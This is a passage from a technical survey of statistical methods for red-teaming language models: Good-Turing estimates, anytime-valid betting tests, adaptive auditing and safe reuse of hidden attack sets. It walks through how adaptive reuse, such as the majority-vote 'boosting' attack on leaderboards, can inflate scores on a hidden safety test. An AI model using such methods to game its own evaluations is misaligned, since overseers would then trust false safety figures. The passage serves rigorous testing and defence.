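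In many red-team tests, each successful attempt produces one kind of failure, such as one harmful answer. Each discovery then counts only once, so the two ways of counting agree and the only remaining error comes from the attacker's learning. If the attacker is still learning to find new weaknesses, the Good-Turing estimate will probably be too low.

### What counts as one kind of failure

A program's code determines which path an input takes, and a tool can record that path automatically. With a language model, someone has to decide whether two failures are of the same kind, and the estimate can depend heavily on that decision.

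Suppose 500 attempts produce 60 successes. One analyst groups the successes by the wording of the attack and finds 40 kinds, 30 of which appear once. Dividing 30 by 500 gives an estimated 6% chance of seeing a new wording. Another analyst groups them by the underlying weakness and finds six kinds, one of which appears once, which gives an estimated 0.2% chance of finding a new weakness. Both estimates can be right because they are for different events.

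Merging kinds of failure can never increase the number of kinds seen only once, so broader kinds always give the same estimate or a lower one. A developer who chose the kinds after seeing the results could make the remaining risk look small. Testers should therefore write down how they will group failures before the campaign starts, and have two people group them separately to see how much their estimates differ.

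Ecologists have this problem too. Böhme cites a study in which experts shown pairs of bumblebee pictures correctly judged whether both were the same species only 60% of the time. Software testers may also disagree about whether a program's behaviour is a bug. But they can count paths without settling that, and language models have no obvious equivalent of a path.

How the tester sorts responses into kinds matters most after a clean campaign, when all the responses are harmless. If the only two kinds are refusals and harmless answers, both will appear many times, and the estimate will be zero however risky the target is. If every distinct piece of text is its own kind, almost all of them will appear once, and the estimate will be close to 100%. Böhme's approach assumes that rare behaviour already seen contains most of the information about unseen behaviour, which has held up reasonably well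 for code. A tester would need to show that this also holds for some way of sorting a language model's harmless responses.

Sample sizes also differ. A fuzzer can run a million inputs in a few minutes, while a red-team campaign may have only a few thousand attempts. If one kind of failure appears once in 1,000 attempts, the estimate is 0.1%, and a second kind that also appeared once would double it.

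The estimate also covers only what the attacker can try. Böhme compares a fuzzer to a net, which can't catch species smaller than its mesh. A learning attacker can narrow its search by returning to weaknesses it already knows, as ASPIRE did when it ran without its exploring component. If an attacker has stopped exploring, a low number of new discoveries is weak evidence that little remains to be found.

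Testers can remove the error that learning causes by freezing the attacker's memory, as they would to measure its success rate, and running it once on each of a set of fresh, randomly drawn cases. They then count the kinds of failure that appear exactly once in these attempts and never appeared while the attacker was learning. Suppose twelve kinds appear exactly once in 1,000 attempts, and the attacker had already found eight of them while learning. That leaves four, so the estimated chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is 4/1,000, or 0.4%. Testers can check this estimate as Lee and Böhme checked theirs, by running another 1,000 attempts and counting how many reveal a kind of failure not seen before.

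## Statistical tests that stay valid when each case is chosen from earlier results

Freezing an attacker's memory makes its results easier to analyse, but also stops the attacker from following up on what it finds. Testers can instead let the attacker choose each case based on earlier results, and use a statistical test that accounts for this. Such a test can show whether the target fails too often on some group of inputs, but it can't estimate an overall failure rate.

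### Why ordinary tests fail when the tester keeps looking

A p-value is the chance of seeing data at least as extreme as the actual data if a hypothesis is true. Researchers usually reject the hypothesis when the p-value is 5% or less, which means they wrongly reject a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time. That guarantee depends on fixing the number of tests in advance.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a target fails at most 5% of the time, and its true failure rate is exactly 5%. A tester calculates a p-value after every test and stops as soon as the p-value is 5% or less. Within 28 tests, the tester has a 12.3% chance of wrongly rejecting the hypothesis, because each check is another opportunity for a chance run of failures to produce a low enough p-value. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, explain that if the tester is willing to continue indefinitely, a false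 rejection typically becomes certain. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated a two-group study in which researchers looked at the data 100 times, and ordinary p-values gave false positives in 37.6% of the simulated studies.

Statisticians have known since at least the 1940s that using the results so far to decide when to stop collecting data can invalidate a standard test. Anscombe named this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. The practice has continued despite these warnings. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. Red-teaming research has the same problem. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), which measured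 how an attacker's attempts became more alike over successive rounds, acknowledges that its stopping time depended on the data and that its intervals are only nominal.

### Testing by betting

*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) proposes replacing p-values with the results of bets. A tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets it against the hypothesis, at odds that give no expected gain if the hypothesis is true. The tester must declare each bet before seeing the result, and then carries whatever stake results into the next bet. A stake that has grown a hundredfold is strong evidence against the hypothesis, though everyone can see that the tester might just have been lucky.

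The tester may choose each bet after seeing how the last one turned out. The test stays valid because, if the hypothesis is true, every available bet is fair or worse, so no way of choosing among them can be profitable on average.

Let $W_t$ be the stake after $t$ tests. It is an e-process if it never falls below zero and

$$\mathbb{E}_P[W_\tau]\le 1$$

for every probability distribution $P$ that the hypothesis allows and every stopping rule $\tau$ that uses only the results so far. In words, if the hypothesis is true, the average stake is at most 1 whenever the tester decides to stop. It follows that

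$$P\left(W_t\ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{for some } t\right)\le\alpha .$$

This is Ville's inequality. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the threshold is 20. The inequality holds because if a tester who always stops on reaching 20 had more than a 5% chance of getting there, the average final stake would be more than 20 × 0.05, or 1, which the definition rules out. The bound covers all the tests together, however many the tester runs, so checking the stake after each one doesn't weaken it.

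The tester can also stop when the stake is 9, publish that result, and let another team continue from 9 with new bets. But a tester who runs 20 separate campaigns, each starting with a stake of 1, can't report only the one that reached 20. The tester staked 20 in total, so if the other 19 campaigns lost everything, the tester has only broken even.

### Six tests against a hypothesis

Suppose the hypothesis is that the target fails at most 5% of the time on every group of inputs that makes up at least a tenth of real use. A tester suspects that it fails about 20% of the time on one of these groups. For each test, the tester picks a group, draws an input from it at random and bets on a 20% failure rate. A failure multiplies the stake by 0.20/0.05, or 4, and a pass multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.842.

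If the chosen group fails exactly 5% of the time, the average multiplier is

$$0.05\times 4+0.95\times 0.842=1,$$

and if it fails less often, the average is below 1. The bet is therefore fair or worse for every group that the hypothesis permits, and the tester may switch groups at will.

| Test | Result | Stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 0.84 |
| 2 | Failure | 3.37 |
| 3 | Pass | 2.84 |
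| 4 | Failure | 11.3 |
| 5 | Pass | 9.55 |
| 6 | Failure | 38.2 |

After three failures and three passes, the stake is about 38, above the threshold of 20. The tester can stop and reject the hypothesis, even if all six tests came from different groups and the tester chose each one based on the previous result.

Too large a bet can lose money even when the hypothesis is false. A group that fails 8% of the time violates the hypothesis, but a tester who keeps betting on a 20% failure rate will tend to lose, because that bet increases the stake in the long run only if the true rate is above about 11%. One solution is to re-estimate the failure rate before each test, using only earlier results, and bet on that estimate.

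Early passes also increase the number of failures needed later. If the first 40 tests all pass, the stake falls to about 0.001, and it then takes eight failures in a row to reach 20. The tester could instead divide the stake equally among 50 bets, one starting at each of the first 50 tests. After 40 passes, four failures in a row would be enough. This suits a learning attacker, which may need many cases to find its first weakness.

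### What the guarantee costs

Tests of this kind needn't require more data than ordinary ones. Ramdas and Wang compare two ways of distinguishing a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with both kinds of error held to 5%. The best test with a fixed sample size needs 280 tosses. A sequential test, which stops when the stake reaches 20 or falls to 0.05, needs an average of 138 tosses if the coin is fair and 139 if it is biased.

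But the threshold of $1/\alpha$ is often stricter than it needs to be. In Patra and Jha's simulation with 100 looks, an e-value procedure gave false positives in 2.2% of studies, less than half the 5% it allowed. One reason is that the stake usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it, as when it went from 9.55 to 38.2 above. Another, identified in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026), is that the stake loses value on average when the bets are worse than fair. In the example, this happens whenever the tester picks a group that fails less than 5% of the time.

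*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) compares e-value tests with clinical trials that change their plans partway through. The two methods are formally equivalent, but trial designers usually try to use up the whole error allowance, while e-value tests often leave some unused so that testing can continue later. A red-team tester who doesn't know how long the budget will last may find that tradeoff worthwhile.

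### The model's hypothesis and the auditor's

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applies betting to the search for failures in AI systems. An auditor, either a person or a program, chooses a group of inputs, draws one input from it at random, scores the system's response and uses the result to choose the next group. The paper defines a failure mode as a group that makes up at least a set share of real use and on which the system's average score is below a threshold.

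The audit tests two hypotheses by betting against each. The model's hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. If the auditor's stake against it reaches 20, the audit has found a failure mode. The auditor's hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will work, meaning that the auditor will settle on failing groups by test $m$ (the auditor's budget) and choose only such groups from then on. If this hypothesis is rejected, the system has passed the audit.

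The two hypotheses can't both be true, since an auditor can't settle on a failing group if no group is failing. Zhou and colleagues show that the auditor can therefore test each hypothesis at the 5% level without splitting the error allowance between them.

Both hypotheses can be false. Suppose a target fails on 30% of requests in Welsh, which make up 12% of its use, and the auditor tests only in English. The model's hypothesis is false because a failure mode exists, and the auditor's is false because this auditor will never find it. The target can then pass the audit without any statistical error, but only because the auditor was weak.

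Zhou and colleagues prove that exactly one of the two hypotheses is true if the budget grows without limit and the auditor is "asymptotically consistent", meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the scores of the groups the auditor selects converge to a value below the threshold. The auditor can settle on a failing group only if a failure mode exists, and a consistent auditor eventually does so whenever one exists. Under these conditions, passing the audit would show that the system is robust on every sizeable group.

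Some strategies have this property, including certain bandit algorithms and random sampling combined with a statistical model that learns where the system fails. But the property concerns what happens eventually, so a tester can't use it to decide whether 200 tests are enough. There is also no obvious way to prove it for a language model that writes its own attacks.

### Why a pass has to wait for the budget

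An auditor can report a failure mode as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid statistical test can usefully declare a pass before test case $m$. Before then, a statistical test with a 5% error rate has at most a 5% chance of declaring a pass, even when a pass would be correct.

Suppose two audits, each with a budget of 40, choose the same groups for the first 39 tests. One auditor never settles on a failing group, while the other finds one on test 40 and stays there. The data from the first 39 tests can't distinguish the two audits, so a procedure with a 30% chance of passing the first system by then would also have a 30% chance of passing the second, which should not pass.

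The auditor therefore waits until test $m$ and then starts betting in the other direction. In the earlier example, with its 5% limit, the auditor might bet that the chosen groups fail only 1% of the time. Each pass then multiplies the stake by 1.042 and each failure multiplies it by 0.2, so the stake reaches 20 after 73 passes in a row. With a budget of 40, the earliest possible overall pass comes at test 112. A single failure raises the number of passes needed from 73 to 112. Betting on no failures at all would reduce the wait to 59 clean tests, but the first failure would reduce the stake to zero.

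Even then, a pass supports only a weak formal conclusion, that at least one of the groups chosen from test $m$ onwards met the standard. Suppose an auditor keeps exploring and runs only one test in ten on a group that fails 20% of the time, with no failures elsewhere. Failures make up 2% of its results, and the system will usually pass in the end, although the auditor has been sampling a failure mode throughout. A consistent auditor would have stopped exploring and kept testing the failing group.

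### Simulated answers and real clinical notes

Zhou and colleagues first tested their method on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. They simulated a model's answers by marking them right or wrong at random, with a chosen accuracy for each subject and level of education. Accuracy in biology and physics was always at least 85%, the threshold for a failure mode. In chemistry, it was 25% to 40% in the worst version, 50% to 75% and 60% to 77% in two milder ones, and 92% to 96% in a version with no failure mode. The minimum share was 5%, and the auditor had up to 250 tests. The team repeated each simulation 100 times.

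The adaptive auditor didn't know the subjects or levels. It trained small neural networks on the text of the questions it had already tested to predict where the system would do badly. It found failure modes far more often than auditors with fixed plans, such as sampling evenly across the known subjects. Bets that followed the estimated failure rate generally did better than fixed bets. Spreading the stake over different starting times improved them further, but made little difference to fixed bets. An auditor that knew the failure mode from the start could finish in 15 to 25 tests, which shows how much of the testing goes to finding the failure mode.

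No method falsely reported a failure mode in the version without one. But the auditors with fixed plans were often too weak to find a failure mode that did exist, so they passed the system. The adaptive auditors also took much longer to pass a sound system, since they kept finding the groups where it did worst. A quick pass may therefore be a sign of a poor auditor. Changing the budget from 40 tests to 10 or 70 made little difference to how the methods compared.

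The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, such as housing and substance use, giving 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, with agreement ranging from 58% to 100% across categories. The overall rate was above the 83% threshold, but 11 of the 28 categories fell below it.

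The auditor started with 20 random comparisons and could make up to 400. Over 40 repetitions, the method that combined estimated bets with staggered starts detected failure most often and needed the fewest comparisons, apart from an auditor told in advance which categories were weak. The adaptive auditor learned to sample weak categories more often, and the correlation between a category's accuracy and its sampling frequency was −0.84.

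Each category makes up only 3.6% of the comparisons, below the 5% minimum for a failure mode, so no single category could count as one. But the 11 weak categories together make up 39%, which made this a fairly easy search. A red-team attacker may be looking for something much rarer.

### When an attacker writes its own input

The guarantee depends on the auditor drawing inputs at random from a group that accounts for at least a minimum share of real use. Most red-team attackers instead compose a single input that they choose because they expect it to work.

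The test can wrongly reject the earlier hypothesis that no group making up a tenth of real use fails more than 5% of the time. Suppose the target fails only on a few odd inputs that make up 0.4% of use. Even a group that contains all of them fails at most 4% of the time, so the hypothesis is true. But an attacker that has learned to write these inputs will succeed on every attempt. After three successes, the stake is 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, and the tester rejects the hypothesis. The attacker has found a real weakness, but not one that the hypothesis rules out. Many jailbreaks are more extreme cases, because ordinary users would never type them.

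Zhou and colleagues recognize this problem for auditors that generate their own cases. They advise describing the result in terms of the process that generated the cases, since the failing group may make up a smaller share of real use than the minimum. Their GPQA simulation also departs from the assumption. When the auditor chose from existing questions, it usually took the single question with the lowest predicted accuracy. This wouldn't have caused extra false alarms, because every kind of question met the threshold in the version without a failure mode. For the same reason, the simulation didn't show what happens when a few bad inputs are hidden inside acceptable groups.

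Several red-team designs meet the condition, or can with small changes. If a company keeps records of real requests, the attacker can name a group, such as requests with an attached spreadsheet, and a program can check what share of the records it makes up and draw a request from it at random. This design works for failures that happen in ordinary use, and for injected instructions if the tester inserts the same ones into every request drawn.

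An attacker can also draw $N$ random candidates and use the best one. This makes any kind of input at most $N$ times more likely to be chosen, so it is no more selective than drawing at random from a group that makes up $1/N$ of the inputs. The bandit built by Zymet's team attacks the top-scoring of 500 random combinations, so it can test groups with a share as small as 0.2%. To meet a minimum share of a tenth, it could pick at random from its top 50. Any conclusion would then apply to the public collection the combinations came from, not to real use.

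A tester with a fixed list of attack scenarios can draw conclusions about that list instead of about real use. If the list has ten equally weighted scenarios, each counts for a tenth of the total, so the attacker may choose freely among them. The attacker may also improve as it goes, provided the hypothesis being tested is that its next attempt on any scenario has at most a 5% chance of success, whatever it has learned. Rejecting that hypothesis shows that the attacker's chance of success exceeded 5% at some point in this campaign. It doesn't show that the same would happen in a repeat of the campaign or on scenarios outside the list.

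All these designs let testers use earlier results to choose where to test next, but none makes it safe to repair the target using a fixed set of cases and then test it on the same cases.

### Why the test gives no average rate

Suppose one group of inputs makes up a tenth of a target's use, and the target fails on 30% of that group and 1% of all other inputs. Its overall failure rate is 3.9%. If an auditor finds the weak group and draws 80% of its tests from it, the target will fail about 24% of the tests. That figure mostly reflects which inputs the auditor chose, and running more tests chosen this way won't bring it closer to 3.9%.

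Rejecting the model's hypothesis sets a lower limit on the average failure rate. If the target fails more than 5% of the time on a group that makes up at least a tenth of all use, it must fail on more than 0.5% of all use. Here the true rate is far above that limit.

A tester who wants the average must know how likely each case was to be chosen. In the example, the weak group got eight times as many tests as it would in a random sample, so each of its results should count one eighth as much. The other cases got 20% of the tests instead of 90%, so each of their results should count 4.5 times as much. The weighted rate is then 3.9% on average. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) uses a more refined correction of this kind when only selected test inputs are labeled, because the unweighted average is biased.

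*CELEUS* (2026) combines weighting with betting, so that the tester can also stop at any time. It starts from a fixed pool of cases and gives every remaining case at least a minimum chance of selection. It divides the correction from each evaluated case by the probability of having chosen that case. In experiments on language models, it reached a target precision with 54% to 62% fewer cases than earlier methods. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) built similar intervals, but found that picking questions uniformly at random sometimes beat its adaptive rules. A rule that gives some questions a very small chance of selection forces the tester to bet cautiously, which slows the process.

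Most learning attackers can't supply the probabilities these methods need. A program that picks attacks from a list can record the probability it gave each one. But a language model that writes a new attack after reading its notes has no such list, and there is no minimum probability that it would have written any other given attack.

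## The theory of reusing a test set

Developers usually test a defence on one set of attacks, revise it based on the results, and test it on the same set again. Adaptive data analysis, a field that grew out of privacy research in 2014, studies how reliable the scores are under this kind of reuse. Their reliability depends largely on how much they reveal about the particular cases in the set.

### An analyst, a sample and a population

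*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an analyst who wants to learn about a population, which is an unknown probability distribution over possible cases. The analyst has a fixed sample of $n$ independent cases from it. Each question the analyst asks is a function that gives every possible case a value between 0 and 1. The true answer is the function's average over the population, but the analyst sees only an estimate, usually the average over the sample.

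Dwork and colleagues let the analyst use every earlier answer to choose the next question, and they assume nothing about how the analyst chooses. An estimate counts as accurate only if it is close to the population average, because matching the sample is easy and may be a poor guide to fresh cases.

In red-teaming, the analyst can be a developer who tunes a defence on a fixed set of attacks. It can also be an attacker that builds strategies from a set of test cases and then reports its success rate on the same cases, as JailbreakSkill did when it wrote new skills for its unsolved requests. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) treats a search loop run by a language model as the analyst.

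| In the theory | A developer tuning a defence | An attacker building strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | A fixed set of attacks | A fixed set of test cases |
| Population | The source that would supply fresh attacks | The source that would supply fresh test cases |
| Question | One version of the defence | One strategy, or a whole library |
| Answer | The share of these attacks that succeed | The share of these cases the attacker wins |
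| Likely error after reuse | Success rate too low | Success rate too high |

If the attacks came from a public competition, the population is only the attacks that the same competition would produce if it ran again. It doesn't include attacks that a different kind of attacker might invent next year, so even a perfect estimate for the population gives no information about them.

### Where the mapping strains

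In the theory, the analyst sees only scores, but developers usually read the attacks and can block exactly those, as in the earlier example of the script with 500 fixed attacks. The guarantees below therefore apply only to attacks the developer hasn't seen. Developers need to study attacks to repair a weakness, so a red team needs two sets from the same source, an open one for repairs and a hidden one for measurement.

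In the theory's standard example, the analyst doesn't know the right answer for each case, but a developer does, because the right response to an attack is always to resist it. A filter that blocks everything therefore gets a perfect score on both the test and fresh attacks, even though it is useless. Once the tester mixes in harmless requests, the filter has to distinguish them from attacks, and the test becomes much more like the theory's example.

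For an attacker, the unknown answer to each case is the strategy that works on it. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that when each case has $m$ equally likely answers, it takes on the order of $m$ times as many questions to produce the same false gain as when each has two. An attacker that saw only its total score would therefore benefit less from reuse if it chose among 16 strategies than if it chose between two. But most attackers see which cases they won, so they can keep the strategy that worked on each one.

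The cases must also be independent, and attacks from one learning attacker usually aren't. If 1,000 attacks came from 20 separate campaigns of 50 attacks each, the safe value for $n$ in the formulas below is 20. The error bound for a single defence is then 30 percentage points, compared with 4.3 points for 1,000 independent attacks.

### A thousand defences fixed in advance

Suppose a developer writes down $k$ versions of a defence before anyone tests them on the $n$ hidden attacks. For each version, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured success rate is more than $\varepsilon$ from the true one. Adding up these chances gives a limit for all $k$ versions together, which Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, use as their starting point:

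$$P(\text{any error exceeds } \varepsilon)\le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 attacks, the bound is 4.3 points for one version, 7.3 for a thousand and 9.4 for a million. It grows slowly because $k$, the number of versions, appears inside a logarithm. Testing many defences on one set therefore does little harm if the developer chose them all in advance.

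Hoeffding's inequality requires each version to be fixed independently of the sample. It doesn't apply to a version written after the developer has seen earlier scores, because that version depends on the sample through those scores. The error can then be much larger than it would be if all the versions were fixed in advance. With $k$ versions and $n$ attacks, the largest possible error grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$, which gives no useful limit for 1,000 versions and 1,000 attacks.

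### The majority-vote attack

Blum and Hardt show how to reach an error of this size with a simple attack on a leaderboard, which they call the boosting attack. To translate it into red-teaming, take a hidden set of 1,000 requests, half of them harmful. A filter must block the harmful ones and pass the others, and its score is the share of requests it handles correctly. The analyst knows nothing about how to recognize harm and proceeds as follows:

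1. Build 100 random filters, each of which decides whether to block a request from a scrambled code computed from its text.
2. Submit all 100 and record their scores.
3. Throw away the filters that scored below 50%.
4. Build a final filter that blocks a request whenever most of the remaining filters would block it.

The random filters' scores scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The 50 or so that survive average about 51.3%, purely by luck. On any one request, the right decision gets an average of 1.3 more of their votes than the wrong one, and this margin has a standard deviation of about 7. The majority is therefore right on about 57% of the hidden requests, but on only half of fresh ones.

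The square root comes from adding up these votes. The average lead grows in proportion to the number of filters, but the scatter grows only as its square root, so the lead relative to the scatter grows like $\sqrt{k}$. Each surviving filter's lucky advantage is about $0.4/\sqrt n$, because scores scatter less on a larger test set. Multiplying the two gives

$$\text{false gain}\approx 0.225\sqrt{k/n}$$

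while the gain is small. Four times as many filters roughly doubles it: 400 random filters give a final score of about 64%, and 1,000 give about 71%. This last error of 21 points is nearly three times the 7.3-point limit for a thousand filters fixed in advance.

Only the final filter is adaptive, since the analyst could have chosen all the others before the test began. Rounding the scores doesn't reliably help either, because Blum and Hardt's proof still holds when the reported scores are off by up to $1/\sqrt n$, or about 3 percentage points on a test of 1,000 cases.

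An honest analyst can make the same mistake. In Dwork, Feldman and colleagues' *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), a simulated analyst had a training set and a holdout set (a test set kept aside for checking results), each with 10,000 examples. Each example had 10,000 attributes and a label, all generated at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets, then built a classifier that took a vote of the 500 with the strongest correlation in the training set. It scored over 63% on both sets and 50% on fresh data.

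A developer does something similar by testing many small filter rules on the hidden attacks, keeping those that seem to help, and then measuring the combined filter on the same attacks. Each check looks harmless, and the developer may not intend to game the test.

### No reporting scheme works forever

There are limits to how far a red team can solve this by reporting something other than the exact score. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) showed that with $n$ cases, no method that runs in a practical amount of time can stay accurate for every analyst who asks about $n^3$ adaptive questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to about $n^2$. Both proofs rely on a standard assumption from cryptography.

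The proofs borrow a technique for catching film pirates. A studio hides different marks in each customer's copy, so that even if several customers mix their copies, the marks in the pirated version reveal who took part. The analyst corresponds to the studio, and the cases in the sample correspond to the pirates. The answers to the analyst's questions are based only on those cases, so accurate answers gradually reveal which cases are in the sample. The analyst can then ask about a filter that blocks exactly those cases. That filter looks perfect on the sample but blocks nothing in the rest of the population.

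The proofs only work if there are far more possible cases than the sample contains, which is certainly true of attacks written in ordinary language. But the analyst in the proofs knows the population and tries to find out which cases are in the sample, and real developers do neither. The theorems rule out a guarantee for every possible developer, but they don't predict what a typical one will do. In practice, reused benchmarks have been much more reliable than they would be in the worst case.

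### Fresh cases and fewer rounds

The safest remedy is to use new cases each time, but this requires many cases. A red team with 1,000 hidden attacks and 100 versions to test could give each version its own ten attacks. The error bound for all 100 versions would then be 64 percentage points.

Fresh cases are necessary only when the developer has learned something since the last test. If the developer submits 25 versions at a time and sees no results until the batch is finished, 100 versions need only four sets of 250 attacks, and the bound falls to 13 points. Dwork and colleagues gave a method that similarly needs more data for each round of feedback, but doesn't need to know where each round begins. A red team can therefore protect a test set much better by returning results in monthly batches than by returning them after every change.

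### Noisy answers from a reusable holdout

In their holdout paper, Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, a procedure that lets an analyst check many results against one hidden set. It needs an open set and a hidden set from the same source.

The developer repairs the defence using the open attacks and submits a new version. The red team measures the success rate on both sets, adds a little random noise, and compares the gap with a threshold, such as 4 points. If 6% of open attacks and 8% of hidden attacks succeed, the gap is probably below the threshold, and the red team replies "6%". The developer already knew that figure and learns only that the hidden rate is close to it.

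Suppose the next version blocks only the open attacks, so that 0% of them succeed but 9% of the hidden ones do. Because this gap is too large, the red team replies with the hidden rate plus noise, perhaps 8.4%. Each such reply uses up one unit of a fixed budget, and when the budget runs out, the hidden set can no longer be used. A developer whose repairs carry over to the hidden attacks can keep using the set for a very long time, because only failures to generalize use up the budget.

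The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee that replacing any one case in the hidden set would barely change the probability of any reply. The developer therefore can't learn enough about individual attacks to tailor a defence to them. The guarantee also covers anything the developer later does with the replies.

In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout stopped the false gain, and the reported accuracy never differed from the true accuracy by much more than Thresholdout's 4-point threshold. In another version, where 20 of the attributes were weakly related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

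The proven guarantee requires far more attacks than a red team could collect, though. With 100 versions, a budget of ten and an allowed error of 10 points, the constants in the published theorem call for a hidden set of about 14 million attacks. Dwork and colleagues used much less noise in their simulations than the proof requires, and say the theorem's values aren't meant for direct use. A red team with 1,000 attacks could still follow the procedure, but it would have to test its choice of noise by simulation.

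### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's alternative, the Ladder, reports a new score only when a submission beats the best one so far by more than a set margin. Suppose the best version of a defence lets 10% of hidden attacks succeed, and the red team sets the margin at 2 percentage points. For a version with a 9% rate, the Ladder reports 10% again. For a version with a 7.5% rate, it reports 8%, because it rounds new scores to the nearest multiple of the margin, and 8% becomes the new best score.

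This leaves the majority-vote attack with little information. Among 1,000 random filters, only about seven on average would beat every earlier one, even if no margin were required, so the analyst would have about seven useful votes instead of 500. Blum and Hardt tried a version of the attack adapted to the Ladder on a test with 4,000 labels. The Ladder's reported score stayed within the error they would expect from chance, while a standard leaderboard's score was badly wrong.

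Blum and Hardt also describe a version of the Ladder that calculates its own margin. It compares a new defence with the best earlier one case by case, and requires the improvement to exceed the standard error of the difference. For example, suppose that out of 1,000 attacks, a new defence stops 25 that used to succeed but lets through 20 that used to fail. The rate improves by 0.5 points, which is less than the standard error of 0.67 points, so the Ladder reports the old score again.

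The growth rates of the worst-case errors, from Feldman and colleagues and from Blum and Hardt, show how much each method helps. The last column ignores constant factors and assumes 1,000 cases.

| Choice of versions and reply | Worst-case error grows like | Change in error when $k$ rises from 100 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, exact scores | $\sqrt{\log k/n}$ | 1.4 times |
| Adaptive, exact scores | $\sqrt{k/n}$ | 10 times, up to the maximum possible error |
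| Adaptive, noisy scores | $k^{1/4}/\sqrt n$ | 3.2 times |
| Adaptive, Ladder | $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ | 1.1 times |

The Ladder's error barely grows with the number of submissions, but it is large even when there are few. For 1,000 cases and 100 submissions, Blum and Hardt's formula allows an error of about 33 percentage points, even with the best choice of margin.

The Ladder also guarantees less than the other methods, because it tracks only the best score so far. A change that raises the attack success rate from 10% to 25% produces the same output as one that makes no difference. That is acceptable in a competition, but a safety team could release the worse version without knowing. To avoid this, the team would have to release only the best-scoring version or check separately for harmful changes.

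Several developer teams can also undo the protection by sharing their results. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that if one participant holds $M$ accounts, the number of cases the Ladder needs grows roughly in proportion to $M$. A red team that serves five developer teams should therefore run one Ladder for all of them or collect about five times as many attacks. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that scoring defences on many criteria at once can also weaken the protection.

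### Counting the bits that escape

The Ladder works because it gives the developer few distinct replies to learn from. Dwork and colleagues' holdout paper turns this into a general rule. If the developer's final defence depends on the hidden cases only through the replies, and there are $N$ possible sequences of replies, then at most $N$ different defences could have come out of the process. The developer might as well have written all of them down in advance. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, give the resulting limit in this form:

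$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of a larger error. This is the bound for defences fixed in advance, with $N$ in place of $k$. A reply of $b$ bits has $2^b$ possible values, so each extra bit doubles $N$. The table gives the 95% bound for 1,000 hidden attacks.

| What the developer learns before submitting the final defence | Bits | Error bound |
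|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 4.3 points |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 10 | 7.3 points |
| Ten exact success rates | About 100 | 19 points |
| Which of the 1,000 attacks succeeded against one version | 1,000 | 59 points |

A spreadsheet with one row per attack therefore uses up a hidden test set faster than dozens of overall scores do, even if it leaves out the text of the attacks. The formula gives only an upper limit on overfitting, so a developer who receives the spreadsheet may not overfit at all, but the red team can no longer use the formula to show that.

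Some yes-or-no answers reveal much less than one bit about the hidden set. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes a procedure in which the analyst learns only whether each hypothesis passed on the hidden set, and stops after one or a few pass. A red team could similarly tell the developer only whether fewer than 5% of the hidden attacks succeed. If the answer is "no" for the first 99 versions and "yes" for the hundredth, the error bound is only 6.4 points.

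The bound stays low because the developer could have planned for all those refusals. Before the first test, the developer could have assumed that each version would fail, written down the next one, and continued until the list had 100 defences. The real process tests the same list and stops at the first success. Nakkiran and Błasiok point out that most of the work of writing the whole list first may turn out to be unnecessary.

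With a bound of 6.4 points, a version that just passes the 5% test could have a true success rate of about 11%. But Hoeffding's inequality is loose for rates this low, and the tighter form that Bertran and colleagues use for pass-or-fail results lowers that limit to about 8%. To publish an actual rate, the red team should keep another set of attacks for a single measurement at the end.

Bertran and colleagues also analyse a one-bit Ladder, which reveals only whether each submission improved on the best so far. With 5,000 cases, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, their bound rises from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. With 1,000 cases, it would rise from 5.3 to 10.5 points. The red team keeps the scores private during development and can publish them afterwards with these margins.

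### Deciding whether each repair helped

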